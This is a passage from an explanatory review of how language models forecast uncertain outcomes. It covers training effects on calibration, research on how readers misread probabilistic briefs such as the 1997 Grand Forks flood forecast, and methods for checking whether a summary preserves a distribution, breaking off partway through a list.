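Coverage doesn't show whether outcomes outside the range fell above or below it. To find out, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models for five quantiles of each outcome (p10, p25, p50, p75 and p90). They scored the answers with the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which compares a whole forecast distribution with the outcome and is lower for better forecasts. They then compared each model's average score with its general capability, measured by an index that combines many benchmarks.

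In the Freeciv games, more capable models made better forecasts 30 turns ahead, with a rank correlation of +0.67 between capability and forecast quality. At 210 turns the correlation was −0.42, so the more capable models tended to do worse. The same reversal, or a negative correlation throughout, appeared in several other series:

| Series | How far ahead | Correlation of capability with forecast quality | 95% interval |
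|---|---|---|---|
| Freeciv, six quantities | 210 turns | −0.42 | −0.72 to −0.02 |
| Synthetic epidemics | up to 210 steps | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
| Synthetic linear growth with a drop | up to 210 steps | +0.61 | +0.30 to +0.82 |
| COVID-19 cases, 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| House prices, 19 US cities | 36 months | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| Hyperinflation, 12 episodes | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
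| US measles, 1,339 state-seasons | 2 weeks | +0.64 | +0.33 to +0.85 |
| US measles, 1,339 state-seasons | 16 weeks | −0.42 | −0.70 to −0.03 |

Yes-or-no questions about the Freeciv games gave the opposite result. More capable models were better at judging, for instance, whether a treasury would be larger at a later turn than at turn 60 (correlation +0.45). The format of the question doesn't explain the difference. When Merrill and colleagues turned the quantile forecasts for four of the quantities into probabilities of exceeding a threshold, the correlation was +0.50 for those probabilities and −0.51 for the CRPS of the same forecasts.

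Both results can be right because a yes-or-no score doesn't measure the size of a miss. Suppose a treasury grows from 300 gold to 600. A forecaster who was almost sure it would exceed 500 gets a good yes-or-no score, even if their p90 was one million. CRPS penalizes that p90 heavily. A leaderboard of yes-or-no forecasts could therefore mislead someone choosing a model to write about epidemics or losses.

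The synthetic series help isolate the cause. Merrill and colleagues generated 50 epidemics with a standard model in which people move from susceptible to infected to recovered. Cases grew exponentially, then declined after a public-health intervention slowed transmission. The language models were given the first 60 days as unlabelled numbers. In a control, the series grew linearly before dropping, and more capable models did better, even when the drop was permanent. The problem therefore requires accelerating growth as well as a sudden fall, because continuing a steep curve for 210 steps can produce a far larger number than continuing a straight line.

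This experiment puts models that notice patterns at a disadvantage. Every epidemic reversed, the intervention came after the last day the models saw, and nothing in the prompt indicated that the numbers were infections. A forecaster that missed the growth altogether could have scored well. Merrill and colleagues also chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because they contained a reversal, so those results can't show how often models would fail in ordinary use.

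The measles data are better evidence on that point because they cover every season, mild or severe, that had adequate records from 1928 to 1962. Each forecast started from 12 weeks of cases, beginning at the late-summer low. Influenza didn't show the reversal (the correlation in modern US data was +0.14), perhaps because its epidemics grow less steeply.

The negative correlations for Freeciv and measles are moderate, and the intervals in the table reflect uncertainty about the choice of models but not about the choice of series. The Freeciv intervals therefore omit the uncertainty from having only 11 games. Excluding any one developer's models never changed the sign, although the measles correlation at 16 weeks halved to −0.20 without Mistral's three models. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Opus 4.6, so later models may behave differently.

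### A high p90 and an anchored p10

The problem at long horizons came mostly from p90. For quantities that could fall, such as treasuries and territory, more capable models were more accurate at p90 over 30 turns (+0.78) but less accurate over 210 turns (−0.57). Capability made little difference to accuracy at p10. The more capable models raised p90 to follow the growth but left p10 where it was.

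The more capable models gave wider ranges, whereas a model that neglected the tails would give a narrow range around the most likely outcome. They extended the range mainly in the direction of the trend and gave too little weight to its reversal. Treasuries fell more than 40% from their peak in 91% of cases, so a large fall was the normal outcome. Yet Lee and colleagues mention an analysis in which about half of the treasury outcomes at the longest horizons were below the stated p10, where only a tenth should be.

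The forecasts' p90 was often too low. At 210 turns, outcomes fell below it only 61% of the time on average, instead of the correct 90%. For measles at 16 weeks, they fell below it only 21% of the time, so most measles forecasts were too low at the top as well. The more capable models gave higher p90s, which brought the share of outcomes below p90 closer to 90%, but they scored worse on CRPS because their overshoots were so large.

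The p90 part of the score adds 0.9 penalty points for each case by which the outcome exceeds p90, and 0.1 points for each case by which it falls below. If there are actually 1,000 cases, a p90 of 800 adds 180 points and a p90 of 100,000 adds 9,900, so one forecast of the second size can outweigh 50 of the first. Several capable models had average measles errors above 100,000 cases, compared with about 400 for some of the best forecasters in the test.

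A health department planning hospital beds might reasonably judge these models differently than their CRPS scores would suggest. It would notice and discard a forecast that exceeded the state's population, but it might miss a p90 of 800 that should have been 1,500. Rejecting impossible values is easy to automate. Merrill and colleagues didn't test whether this would remove the capable models' disadvantage, but it would probably shrink it.

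These results cover forecasts that models make themselves, not their reporting of simulated ones. A model that overshoots when it extends an epidemic curve might still correctly copy the 90th percentile from a table of 1,000 simulated epidemics. The danger to a brief is greatest when the simulation ends before the period the brief has to cover. If the runs cover eight weeks and the minister asks about week 20, the model may extend the curve itself and put its own number in the same paragraph as the simulated ones.

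### Knowing that growth could stop

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 received consumer prices from Brazil's hyperinflation of 1985 to 1989, with a brief description of the type of data. It wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform), adding downside uncertainty", but its forecast still followed the trend, with a median about seven million times the eventual value.

A brief based on this answer could include a sensible sentence about currency reform next to a median that would be almost the same without it. An editor checking for missing caveats would find nothing wrong. It would be more useful to check whether the numbers change when the forecast has to account for reform, for example by asking what p10 would be if a reform succeeded.

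Ignorance wasn't the main problem. Merrill and colleagues asked four models what was happening in the economy during each of the 12 hyperinflation episodes, and 46 of the 48 answers correctly identified the crisis. But naming the subject in the forecasting prompt had very uneven effects:

- For COVID-19, giving the country and start date moved the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39.
- For house prices, it raised the correlation by 0.86, enough to cross zero.
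- For measles and the synthetic epidemics, it raised the correlation by 0.36 and 0.24.
- For hyperinflation, it made no difference.

The COVID-19 result may overstate how much naming the disease would help in a new outbreak, because a model that knows the country and date can recall what happened next. In a fairer test on measles, telling the model only that the numbers described a communicable disease moved the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08, but at 12 weeks only from −0.49 to −0.39. A general reminder that the trend might or might not continue didn't help with COVID-19 or hyperinflation, and helped only partly with house prices.

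More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. Most of the time-series tests used each model's lowest reasoning setting, which could have held back the more capable ones. But among the 11 models that reasoned by default in the Freeciv test, the correlation at 210 turns was −0.56, although this estimate is uncertain with so few models. When Merrill and colleagues let three leading models reason at length about 300 measles series, the models' long-range errors barely changed.

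### How training moves probabilities to the extremes

The overshooting seems to get worse with the training that developers add after a model has learned to predict text, such as preference training. Merrill and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 before and after this later training on 100 synthetic epidemics. At 210 steps, the later training had increased the error at least tenfold in 41% of the epidemics for the 70-billion-parameter model and in 63% for the 405-billion-parameter model. It never did so for linear growth. The later training combined several methods, and the comparison doesn't show which one was responsible.

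Rewarding the best single answer can also remove the tail. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, use the example of a biased coin. If heads is more likely, a model that must predict one toss should always answer heads, because any other policy is right less often. In the flood example, always answering "$2 million" is right 62% of the time. Drawing an answer from the full distribution is right only about 46% of the time:

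0.62² + 0.25² + 0.10² + 0.025² + 0.005² ≈ 0.46

A model trained to be right as often as possible should therefore never answer "$1 billion". This is fine when the question asks for one answer, but it means that how often the model gives each answer is useless as a risk estimate. Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state the probabilities in its answer instead of inferring them from how likely the model is to generate each word.

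Training a model to state probabilities can push its forecasts toward 0 and 1. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The reward was the negative Brier score, which is highest on average for an honest forecast. Yet with one standard training method, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. One question was whether President Trump would mention Ukraine at least 20 times at a press event. The model's written reasoning described the probability as "extremely low, almost zero", and its answer was 0.000.

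The likely cause is the way GRPO, the training method, rescales rewards. GRPO has the model answer each question several times, then subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the model gives two answers, 0% and 10%. Nine times in ten the event doesn't happen, and the answer of 0% earns 0.01 more. One time in ten it happens, and the answer of 0% earns 0.19 less. The answer of 10% therefore earns more on average. But dividing by the standard deviation makes every gain and loss the same size, so the answer of 0%, which earns more nine times in ten, now does better on average.

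Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts fell in the extreme ranges, but some answers contained gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. A version trained with 100,000 additional questions and penalties for garbled or unexplained answers had 13.1% in those ranges, and many of the near-zero forecasts were now above zero. A lower share isn't automatically better, because some events are almost certain. An answer of exactly 0 is harder to defend, since it rules the event out as firmly as writing in a brief that a loss "cannot" occur.

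### Which score to train on

Several scoring rules are *proper*, meaning that honest forecasts do best on average. These rules differ in how much they penalize each kind of mistake, which can affect what a model learns. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on the same 7,076 news questions with each of five rules. They avoided the rescaling that had caused trouble before.

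All five versions were better calibrated than the original on 965 new questions, and all used low probabilities more often. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 11.0 percentage points for the original model, 5.7 for the version trained on the Brier score and 4.3 for the one trained on the logarithmic score. The version trained on a rule that concentrates on mistakes near 50% had a gap of 9.5 points. The Brier-trained version had a slightly better Brier score than the logarithmic one, at 0.1648 against 0.1653.

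The choice of scoring rule matters more when an event is rare. Suppose the flood town's 0.5% chance of a $1 billion loss is correct and a forecaster states 0.1%. Under the Brier score, that mistake raises the average penalty by only 1/625 as much as stating 40% for an event with a 50% chance. Under the logarithmic score, it raises the penalty by about a fifth as much. A model trained on the Brier score therefore has very little incentive to get the smallest probabilities right, even though reporting them honestly still gives it the best expected score.

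Turtel and colleagues weakened that advantage of the logarithmic score by treating every forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%. They did this because a forecast of 0 would otherwise receive an infinite penalty if the event occurred. A model therefore gets the same score for forecasting 0.1% as for forecasting 0. Developers who want a model to distinguish between the probabilities of rarer disasters would need a lower limit and many more examples.

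The experiment can't show how well any version handles a 0.5% risk. The events in the test happened 28.5% of the time, and the calibration measure groups forecasts into ten bins, so very small probabilities share a bin with larger ones. Most versions also come from a single training run. Repeat runs of the Brier and logarithmic versions showed that small differences in overall accuracy depended on the run, so the 0.0005 difference between their Brier scores means little.

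### When the language model is the simulator

A developer can also generate outcomes by repeatedly asking a language model for one possible result and counting the answers. This works only if the model produces each result as often as it should. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, found that a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, often couldn't do this even when it could describe the distribution correctly. They told it that a coin lands on heads with probability 0.5%, the same as the chance of the $1 billion flood, and the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%.

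A brief on such a simulation could contain a large error even if it reported the runs accurately. If the model generated 1,000 outcomes and 678 were heads, "68% of runs" would be a correct description. The developer can't catch the error by comparing the text with the runs, and has to compare the runs with the probabilities that were supposed to produce them. Larger models without the small model's training did no better than it did on types of distribution outside its training set.

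Training can reduce the mismatch. One natural method is to draw a group of outcomes from the model and reward the whole group for how closely its frequencies match the target. But Arabi and colleagues proved that this objective sometimes gives a better score to a model that never produces tail outcomes than to one that samples perfectly.

In one example, a common outcome has a probability of 90%, and 64 rare outcomes share the other 10% equally, about 0.16% each. The model draws 64 times. The distance from the target is the total amount by which outcomes fall short of their correct shares, so lower is better.

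A model that always gives the common outcome misses all 64 rare ones. Their shares add up to 10%, so its distance is exactly 0.1. A perfect sampler produces a few rare outcomes, but about 58 of the 64 are still absent from a typical group, which contributes 0.0905. The number of common outcomes also varies by chance and sometimes falls below 90%, which adds 0.0151 on average. The total is 0.1056, slightly worse than the score for deleting the tail:

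| Model | Missing rare outcomes | Shortfall in the common outcome | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the common outcome | 0.1000 | 0 | 0.1000 |
| Samples perfectly | 0.0905 | 0.0151 | 0.1056 |

As in a small sample of the flood runs, a rare outcome is either absent or over-represented, here at least tenfold. If the flood losses were the target, again with groups of 64, a model that replaced every $1 billion loss with a $2 million loss would score about 0.001 better than a perfect sampler. The objective doesn't account for how much an outcome costs, so removing the town's worst disaster affects the score in the same way as removing any other outcome with a 0.5% chance.

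The proof shows what scores best under the objective for some targets, but it doesn't establish that commercial models have lost their tails in this way. In Arabi and colleagues' experiments, training on the group score barely changed the typical error. They got better results by scoring each draw separately, with a reward that depended on how far its outcome's share was above or below the target. When the reward depended only on the direction of that gap and not its size, training kept rewarding an outcome with a target probability of 0.1% until the model produced it about ten times too often.

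Their preferred method cut the model's probability of heads from 67.8% to 4.1% for the coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. A flood simulator with the same remaining error would still produce about 41 losses of $1 billion in 1,000 runs instead of five.

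## What readers take from a probabilistic brief

A reader can form a false belief from a brief even when every figure in it is correct. Most of the evidence on what readers conclude from probabilistic information is older than language models. It comes from weather forecasting, medicine and climate science, and the studies usually test a sentence or a chart, not a whole brief.

### A flood forecast of 49 feet

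On 27 February 1997 the National Weather Service forecast that the Red River at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and neighbouring East Grand Forks, Minnesota, would crest at 47.5 feet with no further rain or snow, and at 49.0 feet with a normal amount. The record was 48.8 feet. The levees could protect Grand Forks up to 52 feet, according to *1997 Grand Forks Flood By The Numbers* (2022), a fact sheet from FEMA, the US disaster agency. In April the river crested at 54.35 feet. The flood damaged 83% of the city's homes, and 90% of its 52,500 residents evacuated.

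The 49-foot figure was roughly a median. In the 12 years between 1980 and 1997 with a comparable outlook, the river at East Grand Forks reached or passed the outlook's higher figure six times. But *Service Delivery*, a chapter of the National Weather Service's review of the disaster, reports from interviews with officials and the public that many users took the two figures as a minimum and a maximum. Some people thought crest forecasts were certain, others thought the river could not exceed them, and others allowed for an error of 2% to 10%. Even someone who added 10% to 49 feet would have prepared for 53.9 feet, which was too low.

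Early statements gave the 49-foot figure on the condition of "normal" precipitation. On 5 and 6 April a blizzard brought one to three inches of precipitation, more than the outlook had assumed. Forecasters dropped the condition because it no longer held, but they repeated the figure every day until 13 April while they waited for new snow measurements. The National Weather Service concluded that the repetition had made users more confident in the figure. The figure also reassured people because it was only 0.2 feet above a flood that the city had survived.

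On 14 April forecasters issued their first actual crest forecast, 50 feet, and by the evening of 18 April they had raised it in steps to 54 feet. Crews kept adding "just one more foot" to the emergency levees until it was too late to move resources to critical buildings or higher neighbourhoods. The levees failed when the river was between 51.6 and 53.0 feet.

The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* attributes the forecast error to the blizzard and the difficulty of converting river flow into height at levels nobody had measured, so better wording would not have corrected it. But forecasters had information about the uncertainty that the two numbers left out. At one moderate flow, for instance, the river's height had varied by four feet in the past, more than the levees' three-foot safety margin. The outlook also had no scenario for above-normal precipitation.

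The interviews took place after the flood, when people knew the outcome and had reason to blame the forecast. Only an experiment could show how a different format would have changed anyone's decision.

### Numbers, words and "3% of what?"

*Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020) reviews 327 studies and was funded by the US weather agency NOAA. Nearly all the studies that compared forecasts that included a probability with forecasts that gave a single outcome found that the probability improved people's decisions, understanding or trust in the forecast. Ripberger and colleagues rate the evidence for this finding as the strongest in their review. They also found strong evidence that writers should put a number directly next to any probability word, as in "possible (20% to 30% chance)".

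Craig, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures*, similarly concluded from 17 earlier reviews that numbers work better than words and that the two together may work best. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the 17 is a later paper by Ripberger's team. Twelve of the reviews are about health, and most of the underlying studies come from North America and Europe. One of the reviews they list covers 84 studies of patients and healthy volunteers, who understood words less accurately than frequencies and thought the risk was higher when it was described in words.

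Putting a number beside a probability word does not guarantee that readers will use it. Craig, James and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating uncertain future climate risk*, tested 45 people who work for weather and disaster agencies in Madagascar. The material included the phrase "virtually certain [99-100%]", but only 24% chose the correct numerical probability for it. Some participants relied on what they already knew instead of the document. The survey is small and doesn't compare this format with words alone, so it is a reason to be careful with the combined format, but not to drop the number.

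Percentages and frequencies perform about equally well overall, according to Ripberger and colleagues. It seems to matter more whether readers know the *reference class*, the set of cases that a probability refers to. Many people can't explain what a 30% chance of rain means, and some think it refers to part of the day or part of the region. Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed adding that it will rain on three out of ten days like tomorrow. Juanchich and Sirota later told people instead that 30% of simulations predict rain, and the vast majority then chose the correct meaning. In another experiment, the advantage of frequencies over percentages largely disappeared when both formats gave the reference class.

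Simulation runs help readers interpret the probabilities in a brief because they are a natural reference class. Readers could take "a 3% chance of losses above the reserve" to mean 3% of years, households or storms. "Losses exceeded the reserve in 30 of 1,000 simulated versions of next year" leaves much less room for error. It also limits the claim to the simulation rather than extending it to the real river.

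### What a range suggests about its middle and its ends

A range such as "$2 million to $40 million" doesn't show how the outcomes are distributed inside it. In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, Rinne and Mazzocco (2013) tested what 194 American psychology students would assume about this distribution. Each student read about the annual rainfall in four fictitious towns. One town averaged 30 inches, with a 95% chance that any year's total would be within 12 inches of that average. The students then had under 20 seconds to estimate the chance that next year's total would be within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. For a normal, bell-shaped distribution, the correct answers are 38%, 68% and 86%.

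The four towns had intervals of 60%, 75%, 90% and 95%, all taken from nearly the same distribution. Rinne and Mazzocco worked out which shape best fitted each student's three answers:

| Interval the student read | Bell-shaped | More sharply peaked | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 79 students | 83 | 32 |
| 75% | 78 | 68 | 48 |
| 90% | 54 | 55 | 85 |
| 95% | 38 | 62 | 94 |

With the 95% interval, almost half the students answered as if every amount in the range were equally likely. On average, these students put the chance of a total within 3 inches of the average at about 23%, while students who read the same sentence but whose answers implied a sharply peaked distribution put it at about 58%. Each student's distribution was inferred from only three answers, so some students are probably misclassified, but the shift towards flat readings as the interval widened is large.

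About half of the students with the highest maths scores gave flat answers to the 95% interval, compared with 35% of those with the lowest, so better arithmetic didn't prevent the error. The students who gave flat answers may have used proportions. Six inches is half of 12, and half of 95% is about 48%, almost exactly their average answer for 6 inches. By contrast, in *At Home on the Range?*, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) found that more numerate readers were more likely to see a rough bell shape. The time limit in Rinne and Mazzocco's experiment might explain the difference. Dieckmann and colleagues also found that adding a best estimate made a bell-shaped reading more common, and that simple graphs reduced the disagreement between readers.

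In the flood example, a mayor who thinks every loss in the $2 million to $40 million interval is equally likely would expect a loss above $21 million as often as one below it. In the simulation, 870 of the runs within that interval are below $21 million and 100 are above. The mayor would expect an average loss of $21 million, which happens to be close to the true mean of $17.74 million, but would not expect any loss that exhausts the reserve. Assuming a bell-shaped distribution would also be wrong, because the losses are concentrated at the bottom of the range. Rinne and Mazzocco's students did better with narrower intervals, but the central 60% interval for the flood losses is $2 million to $10 million, which leaves out even more of the tail.

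Readers also treat the ends of a range as limits. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, told 248 Americans about two geologists who predicted how far from a river a flood would spread. One gave a 50% probability of 4 to 7 km, and the other a 90% probability of 2 to 9 km. The forecasts are compatible, since one distribution can produce both intervals. Participants then learned that the water had reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, depending on their group. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), they rated the wide forecast 6.06 and the narrow one 3.17.

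The narrow forecast should miss half the time, so a single miss is hardly evidence against it. Participants had noticed the percentages, since 87% correctly thought the geologist with the wide interval was more certain, but they still judged the forecasts by whether the outcome fell inside the interval. A town that reads "90% of outcomes fall between $2 million and $40 million" may therefore conclude after one $200 million flood that the simulation was wrong. An office that fears this reaction has a reason to publish wider and vaguer ranges. But the experiment measured judgments after the event, so it doesn't show that people had thought a larger flood impossible beforehand.

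The effect was weaker when a forecaster described the upper value as one that "can" occur. People then also accepted outcomes beyond it as consistent with the forecast. But Ripberger and colleagues report that people asked to say what "can" happen tend to pick the most extreme value available. A mayor who reads that a bad year "could cost $40 million" may therefore take $40 million to be close to the worst case.

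Charts have related problems. In *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 480 people temperature forecasts either as shaded intervals or as 9 or 22 separate lines. The intervals made people more likely to assume a bell-shaped distribution and to see a narrower range of outcomes as plausible. For the levee that either holds or fails, an interval would thus lead readers to expect a middling loss that occurs in no run. Some readers don't notice that a graphic shows uncertainty, which *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021) calls the *deterministic construal error*. They might mistake the two ends of a temperature interval for the day's high and low.

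### Very small probabilities

The costliest flood outcome has a probability of 0.5%. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky argued that people either ignore such unlikely events or give them too much weight. They offered 72 people a hypothetical choice between losing 5 for certain and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The average loss is the same, but 83% chose the certain loss. This choice is consistent with overweighting small probabilities, which helps explain why people buy insurance.

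A 0.5% annual chance of a $1 billion flood costs the town an average of $5 million a year. A mayor who weighed that risk as the 83% did would pay more than $5 million a year to remove it, while one who rounded 0.5% to zero would pay nothing. We can't predict the mayor's response from the experiment, because its participants saw the probability stated plainly in a two-line problem, and a reader may never weigh a figure in the fourth paragraph of a brief.

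The way a brief states a probability can make a risk seem larger or smaller. Ripberger and colleagues cite evidence that people are particularly prone to misinterpret percentages for rare events. In a study of pregnant women, risks in the form "1 in X" seemed larger than the same risks with a bigger numerator, although the women understood both equally well. "1 in 200" might therefore worry a mayor more than "5 in 1,000". People also tend to read the same phrase as more probable when it describes a worse outcome, so "a slight chance" of a hurricane may sound likelier than "a slight chance" of showers. But people often take "improbable" to mean something that has never happened, with a probability near 1%, when the expert meant 10% or 20%.

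Letting readers explore the simulation themselves could reduce overweighting, since Ripberger and colleagues mention that learning about a risk through experience makes people less prone to overrate it. But it could also lead readers to underweight the risk. If the mayor clicks through 20 of the flood runs at random, there is a 54% chance that none of them exceeds the reserve and a 90% chance that none costs $1 billion.

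The time period a brief should use also depends on the decision. If the risk were the same each year and independent between years, a 0.5% annual chance would become 14% over 30 years, and the 3% chance of exceeding the reserve would become 60%. A council deciding on a levee that will stand for decades needs the longer period. For a council setting next year's reserve, the 60% figure would be irrelevant and could cause needless alarm.

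Readers also compare a probability with the last one they saw. Ripberger and colleagues found in several studies that a "moderate" risk causes more worry if the previous forecast was "low" than if it was "high". A town that gets a monthly flood brief may react more to a rise from 2% to 3% than to the 3% itself, even when the change comes entirely from random variation between two sets of 1,000 runs.

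### Officials and experts

Most of these experiments used students, patients or online volunteers. A brief usually goes to an official, who may know the subject better and has more reason to read carefully. There is less evidence on such readers, but it doesn't suggest that they are unaffected.

At Grand Forks, the National Weather Service asked forecast users what they would prefer and got no consistent answer. Some wanted a single best estimate, and others wanted a full probability distribution. Some would accept a range only if it was narrow, such as two feet. Others wanted a range but said they would use only the highest value, so for them the upper limit is in effect the forecast.

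In the Madagascar study, the share of officials who answered correctly ranged from 24% to 82% across the questions. The officials also read three narratives, each describing a plausible future climate, and over a third thought there were three so that decision-makers could choose the one relevant to their sector. Readers could misinterpret a flood brief with normal, bad and extreme scenarios in the same way. The finance office might plan for the normal year and the emergency office for the extreme one. Explaining that all three scenarios describe the same year, and giving the frequency of each, should make this less likely.

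Doctors also have trouble with probabilities. One review of 52 studies in the table by Craig and colleagues reports that physicians and medical students overestimated some diagnostic probabilities and varied widely in how they understood probability terms. Ripberger and colleagues also cite work in which both experts and non-experts thought an event was more likely towards the end of a forecast period than at the start, although the forecast gave no reason for this.

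Whether options are described as gains or losses affects professionals too. In a study of emergency managers facing severe weather, nearly two-thirds avoided risk when the options were described as gains, a larger share than when they were described as losses. Other studies in the review found that describing losses makes a risk seem larger, so there is no safe rule about which to use. The flood brief can give both by reporting that the reserve was sufficient in 970 runs and insufficient in 30.

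### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

In the studies that Ripberger and colleagues reviewed, people generally trusted a forecast more when it included a probability. The studies mostly contradict some forecasters, who prefer a single number because they expect probabilities to confuse the public or reduce its trust. Large majorities also assumed that a single-number forecast was uncertain, so readers who aren't told how large the uncertainty is have to guess, as the users at Grand Forks did.

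The best-known test of how readers respond to stated uncertainty used facts rather than forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, on topics including immigration and global warming. One was a preregistered replication with a national sample, and another ran on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of numbers.

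A numerical range, such as "The rate in the simulation is 3%, and with 1,000 runs it could plausibly be between 2% and 4%", shows the reader how far off the figure might be. A general caveat such as "All models are uncertain" does not, because it applies equally to a good simulation and a useless one. Ripberger and colleagues make the same distinction. They recommend giving probabilities, but warn that broad statements about the impossibility of knowing the future can undermine trust in a forecast.

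Lower trust is appropriate, however, when the flood simulation is poor, and a brief that kept readers' trust high would then do harm. These experiments mostly measure whether trust goes up or down, but a decision-maker needs it to match the quality of the forecast. A specific caveat, such as "every run assumes that the upstream dam holds", may reduce trust somewhat and still be the most useful sentence in the brief.

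Wide ranges can also make a forecaster seem less credible. In another experiment by Teigen and colleagues, 250 people compared two geologists' predictions of how far lava would flow. One geologist gave a narrow range and the other a wide one, and neither gave a probability. Some 87% thought the geologist with the narrow range used more advanced models. In the flood experiment, where both geologists gave probabilities, 58% favoured the one with the wide range. The experiments differed in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that a wide range looks less like ignorance when readers know how much of the distribution it is supposed to cover.

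### When a language model wrote the text

A fluent explanation can make readers more confident without giving them any evidence. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025), people judged how likely a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be correct. They overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its default explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

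Caveats make briefs longer, as they did in Singha Roy and colleagues' reports. This is a problem because the added length might make readers more confident and cancel some of the caveats' benefit. The extra text in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment was explanation, not caveats, so its effect on confidence may not carry over.

Changing the wording of the explanation helped more reliably. When Steyvers and colleagues reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy better and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This requires that the model's internal confidence is informative and that any later rewriting by a model preserves the wording.

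Hedges can also change what people do with an answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person hedges, as in the title, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had a similar but weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Official briefs normally use impersonal language, so their hedges may affect readers less than the first-person hedges did.

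Both experiments used questions with a correct answer, and the participants were not officials deciding how to spend public money. A hedge in a flood brief is also harder to interpret than "I'm not sure" in reply to a question, which can only be about the answer. The hedge could mean that the runs disagree, that the simulation is unreliable or that the language model had trouble reading the output. A mayor might raise the reserve in the first case, commission a better simulation in the second and ask someone to check the brief against the runs in the third.

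## Measuring whether the text still carries the distribution

A flood brief works if a mayor who reads only the brief forms roughly the same beliefs and makes roughly the same decisions as someone who studied all 1,000 simulation runs. The natural way to test a brief is to have someone read it, ask what losses they expect and what they would do, and compare their answers with the runs. Most automatic measures of summaries don't involve a reader. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) criticizes them for treating quality as a fixed property of the text, regardless of who reads it or why.

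Most of the methods below come from tests on factual questions with short answers. They cover the wording of a text and what a reader, often another language model, can recover from it.

### Accurate but insufficient

Evaluators usually check a text against its source by checking what the text states. *AFDBench* (2026), a benchmark for machine-written weather discussions, scores numerical accuracy, professional style and fidelity to the input data, using 7,732 discussions by forecasters at 13 US weather offices. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's fidelity score from 0.88 to 0.94. But a flood brief can be faithful to its input and still omit the tail, as it does if it mentions only the $2 million and $40 million losses.

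*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) looks for omissions by changing the source. It replaces one fact, keeps the summary as it is, and has a language model calculate how probable that summary is under each version:

Δ = ℓ(summary given the original source) − ℓ(summary given the altered source)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If the summary mentions the fact, changing the fact should make the summary less probable, so Δ should be clearly positive. If the summary omits it, Δ should be smaller. A developer could change the five $1 billion runs to $3 billion and see whether the brief becomes less probable. This test would catch the faulty brief above. But a brief that mentions a $1 billion loss without its frequency would probably pass, even though the mayor couldn't judge from it how much to worry.

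Even exact probabilities can be insufficient. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of two AI agents checking an order. One knows which of two connectors the customer wanted, and the other knows which one arrived. If both types are equally common, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match, and exchanging those reports gets them nowhere. Exchanging the connector types settles the question. Chu and Shen call the difference the *reporting loss*:

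reporting loss = lowest expected log loss from the reported probabilities − lowest expected log loss from all the evidence

The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what turned out to be true. For the connectors, the reporting loss is ln 2 − 0, or about 0.69. In a larger version with 60 orders, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while forwarding the specifications to a language model gave 60.

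Flood briefs can have the same problem. Suppose two neighbouring towns each receive a brief that correctly states a 3% annual chance of losses above the town's reserve, and they consider pooling their reserves. They need to know the chance that both towns have such losses in the same year. Neither brief contains that figure, which could be anywhere from 0% to 3%.

Chu and Shen also separate information lost in the message from mistakes by its reader. Their control is a *full-information reader*, the same model given all the evidence. In one test, the reader received a complete table of 1,024 entries but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. When allowed eight times as much reasoning, it answered all 25. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, similarly distinguishes an *information gap*, caused by evidence the agent never obtained, from a *reporting gap*, caused by forecasting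 badly with the evidence it has. A mayor's mistaken belief about floods can likewise come from the brief or from how the mayor reads it, so a fair test needs some readers who receive the simulation runs directly.

### Judging a text by its readers' forecasts

*Linguistic calibration* originally meant that a model should sound as sure of a single claim as it is likely to be right. Because a page of text has many claims and no single right answer, *Linguistic Calibration of Language Models* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts on related questions. The model can use either "I estimate a 30% chance" or "I am fairly sure", as long as the wording leads readers to the right probabilities.

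Band and colleagues turned the definition into a training method for Llama 2 7B, a small open model. The first stage teaches the model to express confidence at all:

1. The model writes many different paragraphs in reply to the same request.
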